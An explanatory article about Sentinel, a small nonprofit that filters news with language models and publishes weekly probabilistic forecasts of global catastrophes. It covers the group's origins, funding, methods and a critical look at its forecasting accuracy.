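# Sentinel: Weekly Forecasting and Rapid Response for Global Catastrophes

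## What is Sentinel, why was it founded and who pays for it?

Sentinel is a small American nonprofit that looks for early signs of global catastrophes, events that kill or gravely harm people on a worldwide scale. The forecaster Nuño Sempere started it in 2024 and leads it with Rai Sur, a software engineer. Each week its software sorts through millions of news items and social media posts. A handful of part-time forecasters then discuss what it finds and estimate the probability of what might follow. Sentinel publishes the results in a free weekly brief, the Global Risks Weekly Roundup, formerly called its minutes. In the brief of 20 April 2026, for example, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026) reported a 14% chance (range 5% to 25%) that a cyberattack or cyber campaign would cause over $15 billion in damage within a year.

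The forecasters look for precursors, events that raise the probability of a catastrophe in the following weeks or months. Examples might include a navy seizing a cargo ship in a tense strait or a run of unexplained pneumonia in a single city. This work is a form of open-source intelligence because it relies only on public material, including news, social media and satellite images. The worst risks Sentinel considers are existential, meaning they threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, but most of what a given brief covers is far less severe.

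Sempere planned two teams. The foresight team reviews the week's events and gives the probabilities. The emergency response team consists of reserve volunteers who are meant to act when the foresight team raises an alarm. Only the foresight team works every week. In mid-2026, Sentinel described the emergency response team on its website as "somewhat inactive".

Sempere was already known as a forecaster before Sentinel. He co-founded Samotsvety, a forecasting group that won CSET-Foretell, a tournament on security and technology questions, with a score about twice as good as the next team's. Several of its members are superforecasters, people with some of the best scores in such tournaments, and Sentinel drew its first forecasters from the group. Sempere also worked on estimation and evaluation at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and ran a consultancy whose profits later helped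 pay for Sentinel.

### The proposals that came before

In early 2022, before Sentinel existed, Linch Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, proposed a much larger version of the idea. *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (Zhang, 2022) describes a centre modelled on a hedge fund, except that it would turn masses of data into probabilities instead of prices. It would keep these private by default and share them with a few trusted decision-makers in effective altruism, the movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Once mature, it would employ 50 to 1,000 people. "Cold teams" would revisit every question every three to twelve months, "signal teams" would watch the news and data for anything that should change a forecast, and "hot teams" would then revise the forecast within a day. The centre would raise the alarm once the probability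 of, for example, an existentially threatening pandemic crossed a preset threshold.

All this would provide lead time, the time between a warning and the event it warns of. Zhang's main example was a version of Covid-19 that killed everyone it infected. Two or three weeks' notice would let biosecurity specialists drop their other work, some people isolate themselves and others alert friends in government. Zhang called the story for AI "less clean" because nobody yet knew which signs to watch for. The hope was that ten years of research would identify them. One reader replied that the case for usefulness had very little support and asked for examples of actions that lead time would make possible. This was a fair request, and people have continued to make similar ones of Sentinel.

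Zhang had noticed that some effective altruists took Covid seriously early but did little beyond buying masks and food. Some had also foreseen the war in Ukraine and bet on it, but nobody planned how to get colleagues out until the fighting started. One variant of the proposal therefore paired the forecasters with a crisis response unit.

A few weeks later, *Case for emergency response teams* (Kulveit and Leech, 2022) proposed such a unit, called ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team. (Longtermists hold that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority.) Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech had spent much of the pandemic on Epidemic Forecasting, a volunteer research and policy effort in which Sempere also took part. They came away thinking that small teams can matter in a crisis, that project managers are the scarce resource, and that their own group would have done much better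 had it trained together beforehand. ALERT would have 30 to 50 reservists, each at least 90% likely to be able to switch to crisis work on two days' notice. They would train together for one to two weeks a year. ALERT would also have a dormant legal entity with cash in the bank and a permanent secretary to monitor world events.

By October 2022, according to Leech, the project had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, and its search for a director was well advanced. It then faded, and Sempere says only that it "failed to coalesce" in *History and origins of the Sentinel project*.

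### The cheap version

Several experiences made Sempere want to pick the idea up again, especially the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He and the forecaster Misha Yagudin saw it coming about two weeks ahead and won about $19,000 on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events. The winnings are some evidence of foresight, since traders can't profit by agreeing with the market price. But this is one success, reported by one of the winners, so it is weak evidence of how often such forecasts are right. The lesson Sempere drew was that they had two weeks' warning but no means of using it to help enough people leave Ukraine or Russia, prepare for the war or affect its course. Around the same time, Samotsvety published probabilities of nuclear war, which readers told Sempere were useful for making decisions.

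In about December 2023, Sempere posted a proposal on Manifund, a website where people describe projects and donors choose which to fund. *Announcing Manifund Regrants* calls the site "similar to Kickstarter". On Manifund's *ALERT* page, he argued that the idea already had enough theory behind it and only needed to be carried out. Earlier attempts had sought a large budget first, which he thought was a distraction because large funders are slow to act and to trust. He planned to start small, put in his own time and money, and set up an institution only if he had to.

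Sempere inherited little from ALERT beyond some past members and some money from a spin-off project. He never received its list of reservists. ALERT instead wrote to them and pointed them to a new sign-up form, which most never filled in. Quinn Dougherty, an early commenter, and Nathaniel Cooke, an early collaborator, disliked the word "longtermist", so ALERT became plain "Alert". Kulveit then insisted on a different name, and it became Sentinel. Cooke left after a dispute over how to run the project. He wanted more democratic decisions, while Sempere preferred to delegate quickly.

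Sur joined as a cofounder in 2024. Before that, he co-founded Alongside, a cryptocurrency startup that raised over $13 million, and worked at Microsoft on software for training AI models across many machines.

### Why watch the next few weeks instead of the next few decades?

The argument for founding Sentinel starts with AI but does not depend on it. Sempere was confident that AI would be a big deal but much less sure what form the trouble would take, and he had become somewhat sceptical of AI doom. Forecasting requires a specific question, and someone trying to forecast dangers ten years ahead may not know which question to ask. Forecasts also work much better over short horizons. Both points are reasons to distrust detailed plans against particular distant threats, and to expect a good share of the danger to come from threats nobody has listed.

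Such a threat might still become visible weeks or months before it does the most harm. On this view, it makes sense to watch closely, commit late and then move quickly. Kulveit and Leech had already explained why late action might matter more than it seems to. During a crisis, people have a better idea of what matters, more money and attention are available, and powerful actors are making real decisions, sometimes adopting policies that nobody would have discussed a month before. As an example of speed, Sempere and Sur often cite VaccinateCA, a volunteer group that told Californians where to find spare Covid vaccine doses when no official body was doing so reliably.

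Sempere called the project "a bet on variance". The more surprising the future is, the better general-purpose monitoring looks compared with work that assumes a particular future.

By late 2025 the founders were contrasting Sentinel with better-known organisations. Epoch AI and METR measure AI progress through trend lines and benchmarks. Rai Sur and Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, called that work immensely valuable in some futures but too brittle in many others. Sentinel instead follows particular threats as they appear, such as Reddit posts about people whose chatbots have fed their delusions, or new uses of autonomous drones in war. The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting methods and polls experts, and its papers take months or years, whereas Sentinel works in days and weeks. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might arrive. Rai Sur and Sempere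 objected that such a scenario depends on many conditional steps, so one factor missing from the model can invalidate the whole scenario. Their examples were a public backlash over data centres' water use, and AI mattering first through drones rather than chatbots.

These comparisons are assertions from a fundraising appeal. Sur and Sempere say that long chains of top-down reasoning have a poor record, but they give no count of hits and misses for either approach. The two approaches also overlap more than they suggest. Nobody can read millions of items without some idea of what to keep, and the sources they hoped to add included signals chosen "depending on new threat models". Those models may well come from the trend-watchers and scenario writers, so it seems more natural to see the groups as contributing to each other's work than as competing.

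A more serious problem for the argument is that a warning helps only if people can still act in the time left. Some protections take years to build. Two weeks' notice is not enough to work out how to make a dangerous AI system safe, or to build a vaccine factory before a pandemic. Other dangers may give no usable sign, because someone is hiding them or because the first visible event is already the catastrophe. Sentinel's forerunners conceded much of this. Kulveit and Leech allowed that sustained effort long beforehand might be the best way to influence the most important moments in history. Charles He, a commenter, pressed Leech on what an alert organisation for AI would actually do, and said that no one had a good idea. Leech also thought it unusually hard for outsiders to influence conflict between great powers with research and data, which is awkward for Sentinel because much of each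 weekly brief concerns wars.

Fast action depends on slow work in another way. Kulveit and Leech list having a relevant policy proposal ready among the factors that determine whether anyone can act well in a crisis, and someone has to write that proposal beforehand, when things are calm.

These points limit the case for Sentinel but don't defeat it. The argument supports putting some effort into short-range warning, but gives no reason to abandon long-range warning. Zhang said as much in 2022, and Sur and Sempere mostly agree. They want a "sufficiently large component" of the world's work on catastrophic risk to operate at short range, and think too little does now. That is much easier to defend than abandoning long-range work, particularly since Sentinel costs so little.

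### Who pays

The first money came from friends and peers. Sempere had hoped that a few people would each give $20,000 to $50,000. Joel Becker, a friend who had a budget to give away through Manifund, offered $5,000, and Isaak Freeman and Leech also gave. Becker said he had given almost no thought to whether Sempere was the right leader, and he worried that the team might raise an alarm and nobody would respond. By March 2024 the project had about $10,000 from Manifund, plus what Sempere contributed from his consulting, and he was paying himself next to nothing.

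For a while he was not sure he wanted much more funding. In an update on Manifund he wrote that he leaned towards a small project that could last indefinitely over a larger one that depended on a single funder. He also said he had been putting off applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival. He evidently did apply, since by July 2024 Sentinel had reached a second stage of funding, with $85,000 from that fund and a private donor.

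In the autumn, Sempere made a second public appeal, *Fund Sentinel for Q4 2024*, seeking money to go full time, incorporate as a nonprofit, enlarge both teams and hold a reserve for emergencies. It raised $42,384, according to Longterm Wiki, a third-party database of grants. The ledger on Sempere's Manifund profile lists many small gifts, including some of $20 or $25, and one of $10,000. Most of the donors who left comments praised the weekly brief. Several were warier of the emergency team, though one gave mainly because of it.

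That preference has shaped the organisation. When Sempere applied in 2025 to ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, he explained in *Forecasting global disasters* that Sentinel had shifted towards foresight and automated tools essentially because funders were more willing to support them. He sought $1.5 million and raised $50,705, including $50,000 from ACX Grants, which funded 42 of 654 applications that year. Scott Alexander (2025) disclosed in *ACX Grants Results 2025* that an outside funder shared the cost of Sentinel's grant because Sempere helps evaluate applications. If the money ran short, Sempere planned to try the Future of Life Foundation and Open Philanthropy, then subscriptions or services to hedge funds, and if those failed, to shut Sentinel down or shrink it drastically.

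Sentinel's finances looked much better by November 2025, when Sur and Sempere reported having about $700,000 and hoped to fill a budget of about $1.6 million. They were spending about $300,000 a year, so the money would last a little over two years at that rate, or about five months on the larger budget. They did not name the donors behind the $700,000, and the gifts described above come to well under a third of it.

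About $85,000 of the yearly spending went to five part-time forecasters, about $17,000 each, which the founders acknowledged was below the market rate. Engineering consisted of half a full-time post, a newly hired junior developer at $3,000 a month, and about $500 a month in fees for AI models and other online services. With the full budget, the founders would have raised spending on forecasting to $264,000 a year and engineering to three full-time posts. They also put the combined cost of an alert system, a head of emergency response, a fund for rapid deployment and a set of drills at $425,000, but had no funding for any of these.

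Readers supply a little of the income. The brief had 3,936 subscribers in November 2025, up from 552 a year earlier, and 39 of them paid a total of $26,100 a year. That covers roughly a twelfth to a ninth of the spending. Paying subscribers give about $670 each for a newsletter that anyone can read free, so their payments are closer to donations than to sales. When a reader asked whether the team might fund itself through prediction markets, Sempere replied that doing it well would take too much of his time, but that he was considering it in case Sentinel failed.

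Sentinel was still small in mid-2026, when its website listed five people on the foresight team: Sempere, Vidur Kapur, Tolga Bilge, Leif Sigrúnsson and someone listed only as Lisa, presumably the Lisa Murillo of the November 2025 appeal. Kapur, Bilge and Murillo are all superforecasters. Murillo concentrates on biological and geopolitical risks, and Bilge also works on AI policy at the campaign group ControlAI. Sur and Sempere say that about half the forecasters lean left and half lean right, which they think makes a warning more credible to readers on the right. The brief was still coming out weekly, and Sentinel's audio edition had reached issue 22 for the year by about the start of June. On its website, Sentinel was still seeking donations, a technical hire, more forecasters, help with social media and "potentially someone to lead emergency response".

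## How does Sentinel turn a week of news into probabilities?

The brief usually comes out on a Monday. The five part-time forecasters could read only a tiny fraction of the millions of items that Sentinel processes, so language models first discard most of the week's news and posts, and a person sorts through the rest before the forecasters discuss it.

### Gathering and filtering

The main program is named after the all-seeing eye in *The Lord of the Rings*. Sempere's *Eye of Sauron*, its documentation, lists the main sources as Google News, GDELT (a free database of news from around the world), a Chinese military news site and Wikipedia's current events page. Twitter was still being added in that version. The program also collects stories from CNN and the technology forum Hacker News, announcements of weapons sales, and the White House's list of presidential actions.

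The program looks for events that could kill more than a million people, and for precursors of such events. Sempere calls this "existentially important news", though a million deaths is about one person in 8,000, far short of extinction. In practice, including precursors matters more than the exact number of deaths, because almost any war, outbreak or new AI model might lead to something terrible, so the language model has a lot of discretion over what counts.

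After the filter, the software groups similar items, since a single air strike can produce dozens of near-identical articles. Someone then works through the groups in a plain text window, opening summaries, hiding stories that contain a given keyword and marking whole groups as done. The remaining stories go to the forecasters.

The 2024 version was much cruder. It searched the news for a list of keywords, passed the results to a language model and emailed the forecasters about anything that seemed urgent enough. Sempere admitted that this was overwhelming at first. An early release of Sentinel's *Eye of Sauron* already had the main news sources but did not group similar stories. Anyone can inspect the code, but it is not strictly open source because its licence forbids commercial use. Sempere was reluctant to give away part of what he considers Sentinel's edge.

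Social media needed separate tools because it consists of many small sources. Sentinel built one for Twitter and had begun one for Reddit by November 2025. That month, Sur and Sempere described a plan to follow about 100,000 subreddits, Reddit's topic-based forums. They hoped to find early signs of AI incidents, new diseases and social unrest. At about 50 cents per subreddit for a shallow reading, one pass would cost $50,000. Weekly passes would cost $2.6 million a year, almost nine times Sentinel's total spending at the time. Sentinel was spending about $500 a month on AI models and similar services, which would cover roughly 230 subreddits a week.

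The solution was to run a cheap model over everything first and use expensive ones only on whatever looked promising. Sur and Sempere reported that this still gave useful signals. But to scan all 100,000 subreddits weekly on the $50,000 a year they hoped to spend on such services, the average cost would have to fall to about one cent per subreddit scan. By April 2026, Sempere was linking to public pages of intermediate results from both Twitter and Reddit, including a Reddit page on AI threats.

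### What the forecasters do with it

Sempere ran the foresight team for its first few weeks in 2024, then handed it to the forecasters, one of whom leads it each week. They discuss the week's events and give their own probabilities for selected questions. Sentinel does not say whether they choose their probabilities before or after hearing each other's. The order matters because pooling works best when people make different mistakes, and discussion can lead them to make the same mistakes.

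The briefs occasionally include a forecaster's reasoning. In January 2026, Sentinel's *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026) reported forecasts of whether Iran's regime would fall before April. One forecaster thought this unlikely because protests had died down, a US strike might not topple the leadership, and the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, had more than 100,000 members, so any fighting could last beyond March. The forecaster still thought it more likely than the historical rate of roughly 3% to 4% a year, based on changes of regime around 1921–1925, in 1953 and in 1979. Another argued that Iran might soon be unable to pay the Guards and that a US strike looked very likely. The pooled forecast was 17%, with a range of 10% to 24%. The historical rate gives about 0.6% for two months, so nearly all of the 17% came from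 the forecasters' reading of current events.

Most of Sentinel's forecasts consist of one pooled probability and a range. In late April 2026, for instance, it reported a 47% chance (33% to 70%) that the US would end its naval blockade of Iranian ports before June.

### One brief in detail

Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026), the brief for the last full week of June, opens with a summary and then has sections on geopolitics, technology and AI, biological risks, and nature and climate. Many other briefs also have a section on the economy. That week the forecasters answered six questions:

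| Question | Pooled figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Will shipping through the Strait of Hormuz exceed half its pre-war level on 15 July 2026? | 43% | 30% to 62% |
| Will it do so on 15 October 2026? | 71% | 60% to 80% |
| Will Ukraine control all of Crimea by the end of 2026? | 14% | 3% to 75% |
| Will Putin still be Russia's president on 1 July 2027? | 87% | 65% to 94% |
| Will more than 5,000 Pakistani security personnel be killed in 2026? | 3.4% | 0.1% to 15% |
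| Will an AI model above a set level of ability be on unrestricted public release before 2027? | 65% | 59% to 70% |

The exact wording mattered in the shipping question. On 24 June more than 60 ships passed through the strait, over half the pre-war daily average. That did not settle the question, because the forecasters had specified a seven-day average above 52. Iran fired on a ship soon afterwards and traffic fell again.

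The AI question came from the news that OpenAI had announced its GPT-5.6 models but was restricting their release at the Trump administration's request, and that the government had only partly lifted a ban on Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody can score a forecast of whether the public will keep getting the strongest AI, so the forecasters set a threshold of 165 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They asked whether a model that reached it would be available to the public in the US and globally, free of US export controls, before 2027. For comparison, they thought GLM 5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, would score about 150 to 155.

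This makes the question answerable but narrower. If a company released a model that scores 166 and held back a far stronger one, the answer would be yes, but the original worry would remain.

Sometimes one event leads to several questions. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. The forecasters' average estimate of when an equivalent model would be openly available was 15 December 2026. A week later they gave the 14% chance of a cyberattack costing more than $15 billion, citing three computer worms from the early 2000s as attacks that had cost that much. They also gave a 1.6% chance that a cyberattack would be followed within ten trading days by a fall of at least 27% in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

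### How are the figures pooled, and what do the colours mean?

The range appears to run from the lowest individual answer to the highest. Sentinel does not state this, but in April 2026 it attributed a 7% upper limit on one question to a single forecaster. A narrow range therefore means that the forecasters agreed, though each may still have been unsure.

Sentinel does not say how it calculates the pooled figure, but it can't always be a plain average. On the Crimea question, the answers ranged from 3% to 75% and the pooled figure was 14%. Sentinel's website listed five people. If one of them answered 75% and the other four answered 3%, the average would be 17.4%. A plain average of 14% would need at least seven people.

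In April, the forecasters estimated the cyberattack damage that had only a 5% chance of being exceeded within a year. Their pooled figure was $78 billion. The range was $10 billion to $300 billion, and the median, presumably of their individual answers, was $100 billion. So the pooled figure was not the median. It could not have been a plain average either, since five answers with that range and median would average at least $104 billion.

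Both cases would fit a geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together and takes a root, so that one very high answer has less influence. For probabilities, forecasters can apply it to the odds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the five answers on Crimea were 3%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 75%. The plain average would be 22%, the median 10% and the geometric mean of the odds 14%, so the choice of method can double the published figure when forecasters disagree this much. The geometric mean is a guess at Sentinel's method. Sentinel may also use different methods for different questions, since it once corrected a "median of medians" for the arrival of superintelligence from 2039 to 2031.

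One reader called the Crimea range "utterly insane", arguing that Russia supplies its southern front mainly by land through Mariupol and Melitopol, and that making Crimea hard to live in would not help Ukraine's depleted army retake it. The range is useful because it shows that one forecaster held an unusual view, but the brief does not give that forecaster's reasons, so readers can't tell whether to take the 75% seriously.

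The figures also vary between versions. For Crimea, the summary of the same brief has 14% (3% to 75%) and the body has 15% (5% to 75%), a minor difference. The gap is larger for the chance that Israel would carry out fewer than 30 airstrikes in part of Lebanon in June, which is 48% in the April newsletter but 65% in the description of the audio edition.

Each title also begins with a coloured mark, either a green square or a yellow circle. Green means Sentinel sees no signals of an approaching catastrophe in the short term. It seems to derive from the "Risk: Low" label that Sentinel put on its website updates in 2024. Yellow presumably means higher risk, but Sentinel does not define it or say what would trigger a change.

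The mark does not simply follow the amount of bad news. The January brief was green even though the forecasters saw a 66% chance of a US strike on Iran before April. The briefs from 13 April to 11 May 2026 were yellow, during the US blockade of Iranian ports and the alarm over Mythos. The 18 May brief was green again, though it reported that the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency over Ebola. Green may well have been right, since a regional war or outbreak can be terrible without threatening the whole world, but outsiders can't check this without a stated rule.

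### What can the process miss?

The filter may discard an important item, because early signs of a catastrophe often look trivial. For example, a few reports of odd symptoms on a local forum will not resemble an event that could kill a million people. Such a mistake would be hard to notice, since the forecasters never see the discarded items. Sentinel could estimate how often this happens by having someone read a random sample of them, but it has not reported doing so.

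A danger can also get through the filter without becoming a forecasting question. The late June brief reported that Ebola deaths had risen from 256 to 360 in a week. Earlier briefs had several Ebola forecasts, but this one had no new ones. It also covered a fungus that had infected more than 11,000 people in South America. One forecaster feared that the fungus would be extremely hard to remove from any new area, but the team gave no probability that it would spread.

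It is even harder to ask about a danger that nobody has imagined, yet Sentinel was founded partly to catch threats missing from everyone's list. In July 2025 the brief had a heading for "gray swans", or surprising threats, with the entry "None detected this week". When a reader could not tell whether this was a joke, Sempere replied that it partly was, but that a foresight team might detect some fraction of the events that surprise everyone else. The heading does not appear in the outlines of the briefs from April to June 2026.

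Most of the original sources are news outlets, so the software will also tend to find what journalists have already found. The audio edition gives a rough measure of how Sentinel's attention shifts. It had no section on biological risks on 27 April 2026 and a 29-second one a week later, but by 25 May, with Ebola spreading, the section took up six of the 16 minutes. Sentinel could have been chasing headlines or following a growing danger. Scanning Reddit and Twitter might help, because people sometimes post about strange symptoms before a reporter hears of them. Sur and Sempere point to an online discussion of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, in Cuba.

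In spring 2026, Sentinel relayed a risk that another organisation had detected. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had forecast a 61% chance of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that changes weather around the world, and a 25% chance of an exceptionally strong one. Sentinel added that, if El Niño began that autumn, there might be about a 4% risk of a huge storm and flood in California over the following year. Some estimates put the damage from such a flood at nearly $1 trillion. When the agency's newer model runs showed even stronger warming, one forecaster raised the 4% estimate to 6% or 7%. The brief also warned of drought in southern Africa, made worse by the loss of fertiliser shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

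Government scientists detected this risk. Sentinel worked out what might follow and told people who don't read climate forecasts. That can be valuable, but it is not evidence that Sentinel's scanning finds risks first. Sentinel also relays other people's probabilities. One autumn 2025 brief included the chance of a US government shutdown among its "Forecaster estimates", though the figures came from Polymarket, a prediction market.

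### Other output and readers

When something alarming happens, the team sometimes publishes a separate analysis without waiting for Monday. PodcastAI dates the audio version of Sentinel's piece on Israel's strikes on Iran to 13 June 2025, the day the strikes began. Other special pieces cover a possible clash between the US president and the Supreme Court, addictive AI companions, and drone warfare. The team also contributed to Scott Alexander's article on H5N1 bird flu.

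Sentinel releases a narrated version of the brief as a podcast, which took Sur a month of full-time work to set up. It had released 59 episodes by late February 2026. The podcast app Castbox showed 144 plays and two subscribers, so the audience may be small, though most listeners probably use other apps. Episodes have become shorter, from 27 minutes for one in June 2025 to 13 to 16 minutes in spring 2026.

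The written brief reaches far more people. By about June 2026, Sempere and the other writers had published 108 issues, all free. The brief had 3,936 subscribers in November 2025, the latest count, when Sentinel also had 21,900 Twitter followers and 1,000 to 30,000 weekly views there. Sur and Sempere say that the readers include people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the US government, but they don't say how many or how those people use it. In 2024, Sempere called the weekly minutes a byproduct of the team's work, but by late 2025 the founders were counting on the brief to build the reputation and audience they would need in a crisis.

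## How accurate are Sentinel's forecasts, and could AI replace them?

Sentinel has published one overall measure of its accuracy, a Brier score of 0.1777, which Sur and Sempere reported with a calibration chart in November 2025. Sentinel does not seem to have published a newer figure. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If someone gives an event a 70% chance, the score for that question is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't.

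### What does a score of 0.1777 mean?

Sentinel's score of 0.1777 is better than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% to everything, but how good it is depends on how often the events happen. If only one event in ten happens, someone who answers 10% every time scores 0.81 on that event and 0.01 on each of the other nine, which averages 0.09. That is about half of Sentinel's score, and it takes no insight into which event will happen.

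In general, if a share *b* of the events happen, always answering *b* gives a score of *b*(1 − *b*). The meaning of Sentinel's score therefore depends heavily on *b*:

| Share of events that happen | Score from always answering that share | How 0.1777 compares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | About twice as bad |
| 23% | 0.18 | The same |
| 40% | 0.24 | 26% better |
| 50% | 0.25 | 29% better |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Sentinel because nobody knows the share in advance. But readers need the share to judge the score, and Sur and Sempere's text gives neither that nor the number of questions.

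Sentinel says it is unclear what to compare its score with, because it doesn't select questions for difficulty. It suggests the score of Metaculus, a forecasting website, on AI questions, or the scores of individual Samotsvety forecasters. Neither comparison would show much about relative accuracy unless everyone had answered the same questions at about the same time.

Prediction markets offer a better comparison. In early November 2025, Sentinel gave a 52% chance that the US would carry out an airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December, and noted that Polymarket was at 50%. Recording the market price beside every forecast that had one would take almost no effort, and would allow a fair comparison of scores on the same questions. This would show whether Sentinel's forecasters add anything to market prices, though many of their questions have no market.

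Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts. With only 20 forecasts of about 70%, a perfectly calibrated team would usually see anywhere from 10 to 18 of the events happen. Good calibration also isn't enough to make forecasts useful, because the person who always answers 10% in the example above is perfectly calibrated. A useful forecaster also has to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

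These measures are least informative about the forecasts that matter most to Sentinel. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81. Those scores are fairly close, although the second forecaster's probability was ten times as high. In every year without a catastrophe, the first forecaster scores slightly better. Sentinel's 1.6% chance of a cyberattack followed by a stock market crash could be too low by a factor of five, and it would probably take years to find out.

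### Some forecasts that events have settled

A few individual forecasts give a better feel for what the team gets right and wrong. These six come from briefs between November 2025 and May 2026:

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December 2025 | 52% | No | 0.27 |
| US military intervention in Latin America in 2026 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
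| US strike on Iran before April 2026 | 66% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Change of regime in Iran before April 2026 | 17% | No | 0.03 |
| Democrats win the US Senate in November 2026 | 41% | Yes | 0.35 |
| Federal regulation of all new frontier AI releases by 3 November 2026 | 32% | No, read strictly | 0.10 |

Sentinel's Iran forecasts look good. In late January 2026, it noted that US strikes on Iran are rare in any given two months and that Trump had said one might not be necessary, but still put the chance of a strike at 66%. The war had begun by 1 March, when Iran attacked Amazon's data centres, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily. The forecasters were also right to distinguish sharply between a strike and the fall of the regime. Their question on the regime's fall required the Revolutionary Guards to lose power, but in April the Guards were firing on ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

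Sentinel put the chance of an airstrike on Venezuela before December at 61%, then lowered it to 52% a week later. No airstrike came by the deadline, but about five weeks after it, in early January, American forces attacked Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. The Brier score treats this like any other miss, but for someone in Caracas who had prepared for an attack in November, those preparations would still have been useful in January. The 90% forecast, from brief 52 of 2025, scored almost perfectly, but it deserves less credit than the score suggests because it covered a whole region for a whole year, and the US had been moving warships towards Venezuela since at least October.

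Sentinel also says it reported in October 2025 that Delcy Rodríguez may have been in contact with US officials through intermediaries. Rodríguez became Venezuela's interim president after the raid, and later news reports suggested that she had made a deal with the Trump administration before Maduro's capture. A lead like this may be more useful to a reader than another probability, but forecasting scores don't measure it.

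The Senate forecast was the worst of the six. In April 2026, Sempere published a 41% chance that Democrats would win the Senate, with individual forecasters' answers ranging from 10% to 63%. Democrats later won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The 41% forecast was not a serious error, since events given that probability should happen about two times in five, but the 10% forecast was much further off.

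The AI forecast shows how much can depend on a question's wording. According to X-Risk Daily's May 2026 account, Sentinel gave a 32% chance that the federal government would regulate every new model release from the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI), either by executive order or by legislation. Legal experts doubted that the president could require such vetting without Congress.

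In June, Trump did sign an executive order on frontier models, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the order's evaluation and early-access scheme as voluntary. Sentinel's late June brief also covered limits imposed that month on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

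On a strict reading, the event did not happen, because the order was voluntary and the export controls came from an agency using existing powers against one company's models. But a reader who wanted to know whether the US government would start deciding which AI models the public could use would reasonably say that it happened within weeks. The forecast's squared error is 0.10 if the event did not happen and 0.46 if it did. A broader question would have avoided this ambiguity. For example, experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict an AI release by 2030, which the June action seems to satisfy.

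Six selected cases can't establish how accurate Sentinel's forecasts are, and they aren't six separate tests, since two concern Iran and two concern Venezuela. Their average squared error is 0.15 if the AI forecast counts as a no and 0.21 if it counts as a yes, so how one question's wording is interpreted determines whether the team looks better or worse than its published score of 0.1777. Sentinel would need to publish every forecast with its exact wording, date and outcome for readers to measure its accuracy.

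Such a list would also help catch mistakes. In one brief, Sentinel assumed that oil would cost $150 a barrel if Trump escalated and $80 otherwise, and calculated from the current price that traders saw a 13% chance of escalation. A reader pointed out that the correct answer was 43%, and Sentinel fixed the error.

### When does Sentinel expect superhuman AI?

Sentinel's most important forecast may be the one that will take longest to resolve. The team asked its forecasters when an AI system would be "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", assuming that no catastrophe came first and that neither governments nor AI companies slowed things down. Each gave a median, the date by which they thought there was a 50% chance of this happening. The five medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The forecasters were very unsure. One saw a 10% chance of it happening by October 2027,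 while at least one saw more than a 10% chance that it would never happen.

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published by Defense One and Nextgov/FCW, reports that by November 2026 the date had moved to about 2028. The article gives the earlier date as 2031, which matches Sentinel's own, so it presumably refers to the same question. If the same five people answered and Sentinel again took the middle answer, at least three now expect superhuman AI by about 2028. None had given a median before 2030, so most of the team would have moved their forecasts earlier.

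The definition is loose. One reader suggested borrowing a stricter one from the AI Futures Project, which requires the AI's lead over the best humans to be more than twice the best humans' lead over ordinary professionals. The reader's own forecast could be anywhere from a few years to a few centuries away, depending on the definition. Sentinel replied that for a periodical it made little sense to "sweat the operationalization much". A loose definition may be fine for giving a rough idea of the forecasters' views, but it will make the forecast hard to score. The assumption of no slowdown will make it harder still, since people could argue over whether a government restriction like the one in June counts as a slowdown.

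The new date comes from a field with a poor recent record of forecasting AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

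Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it scored 94% by September. Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so many of the forecasts assumed something between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread how benchmark scores rise. They follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

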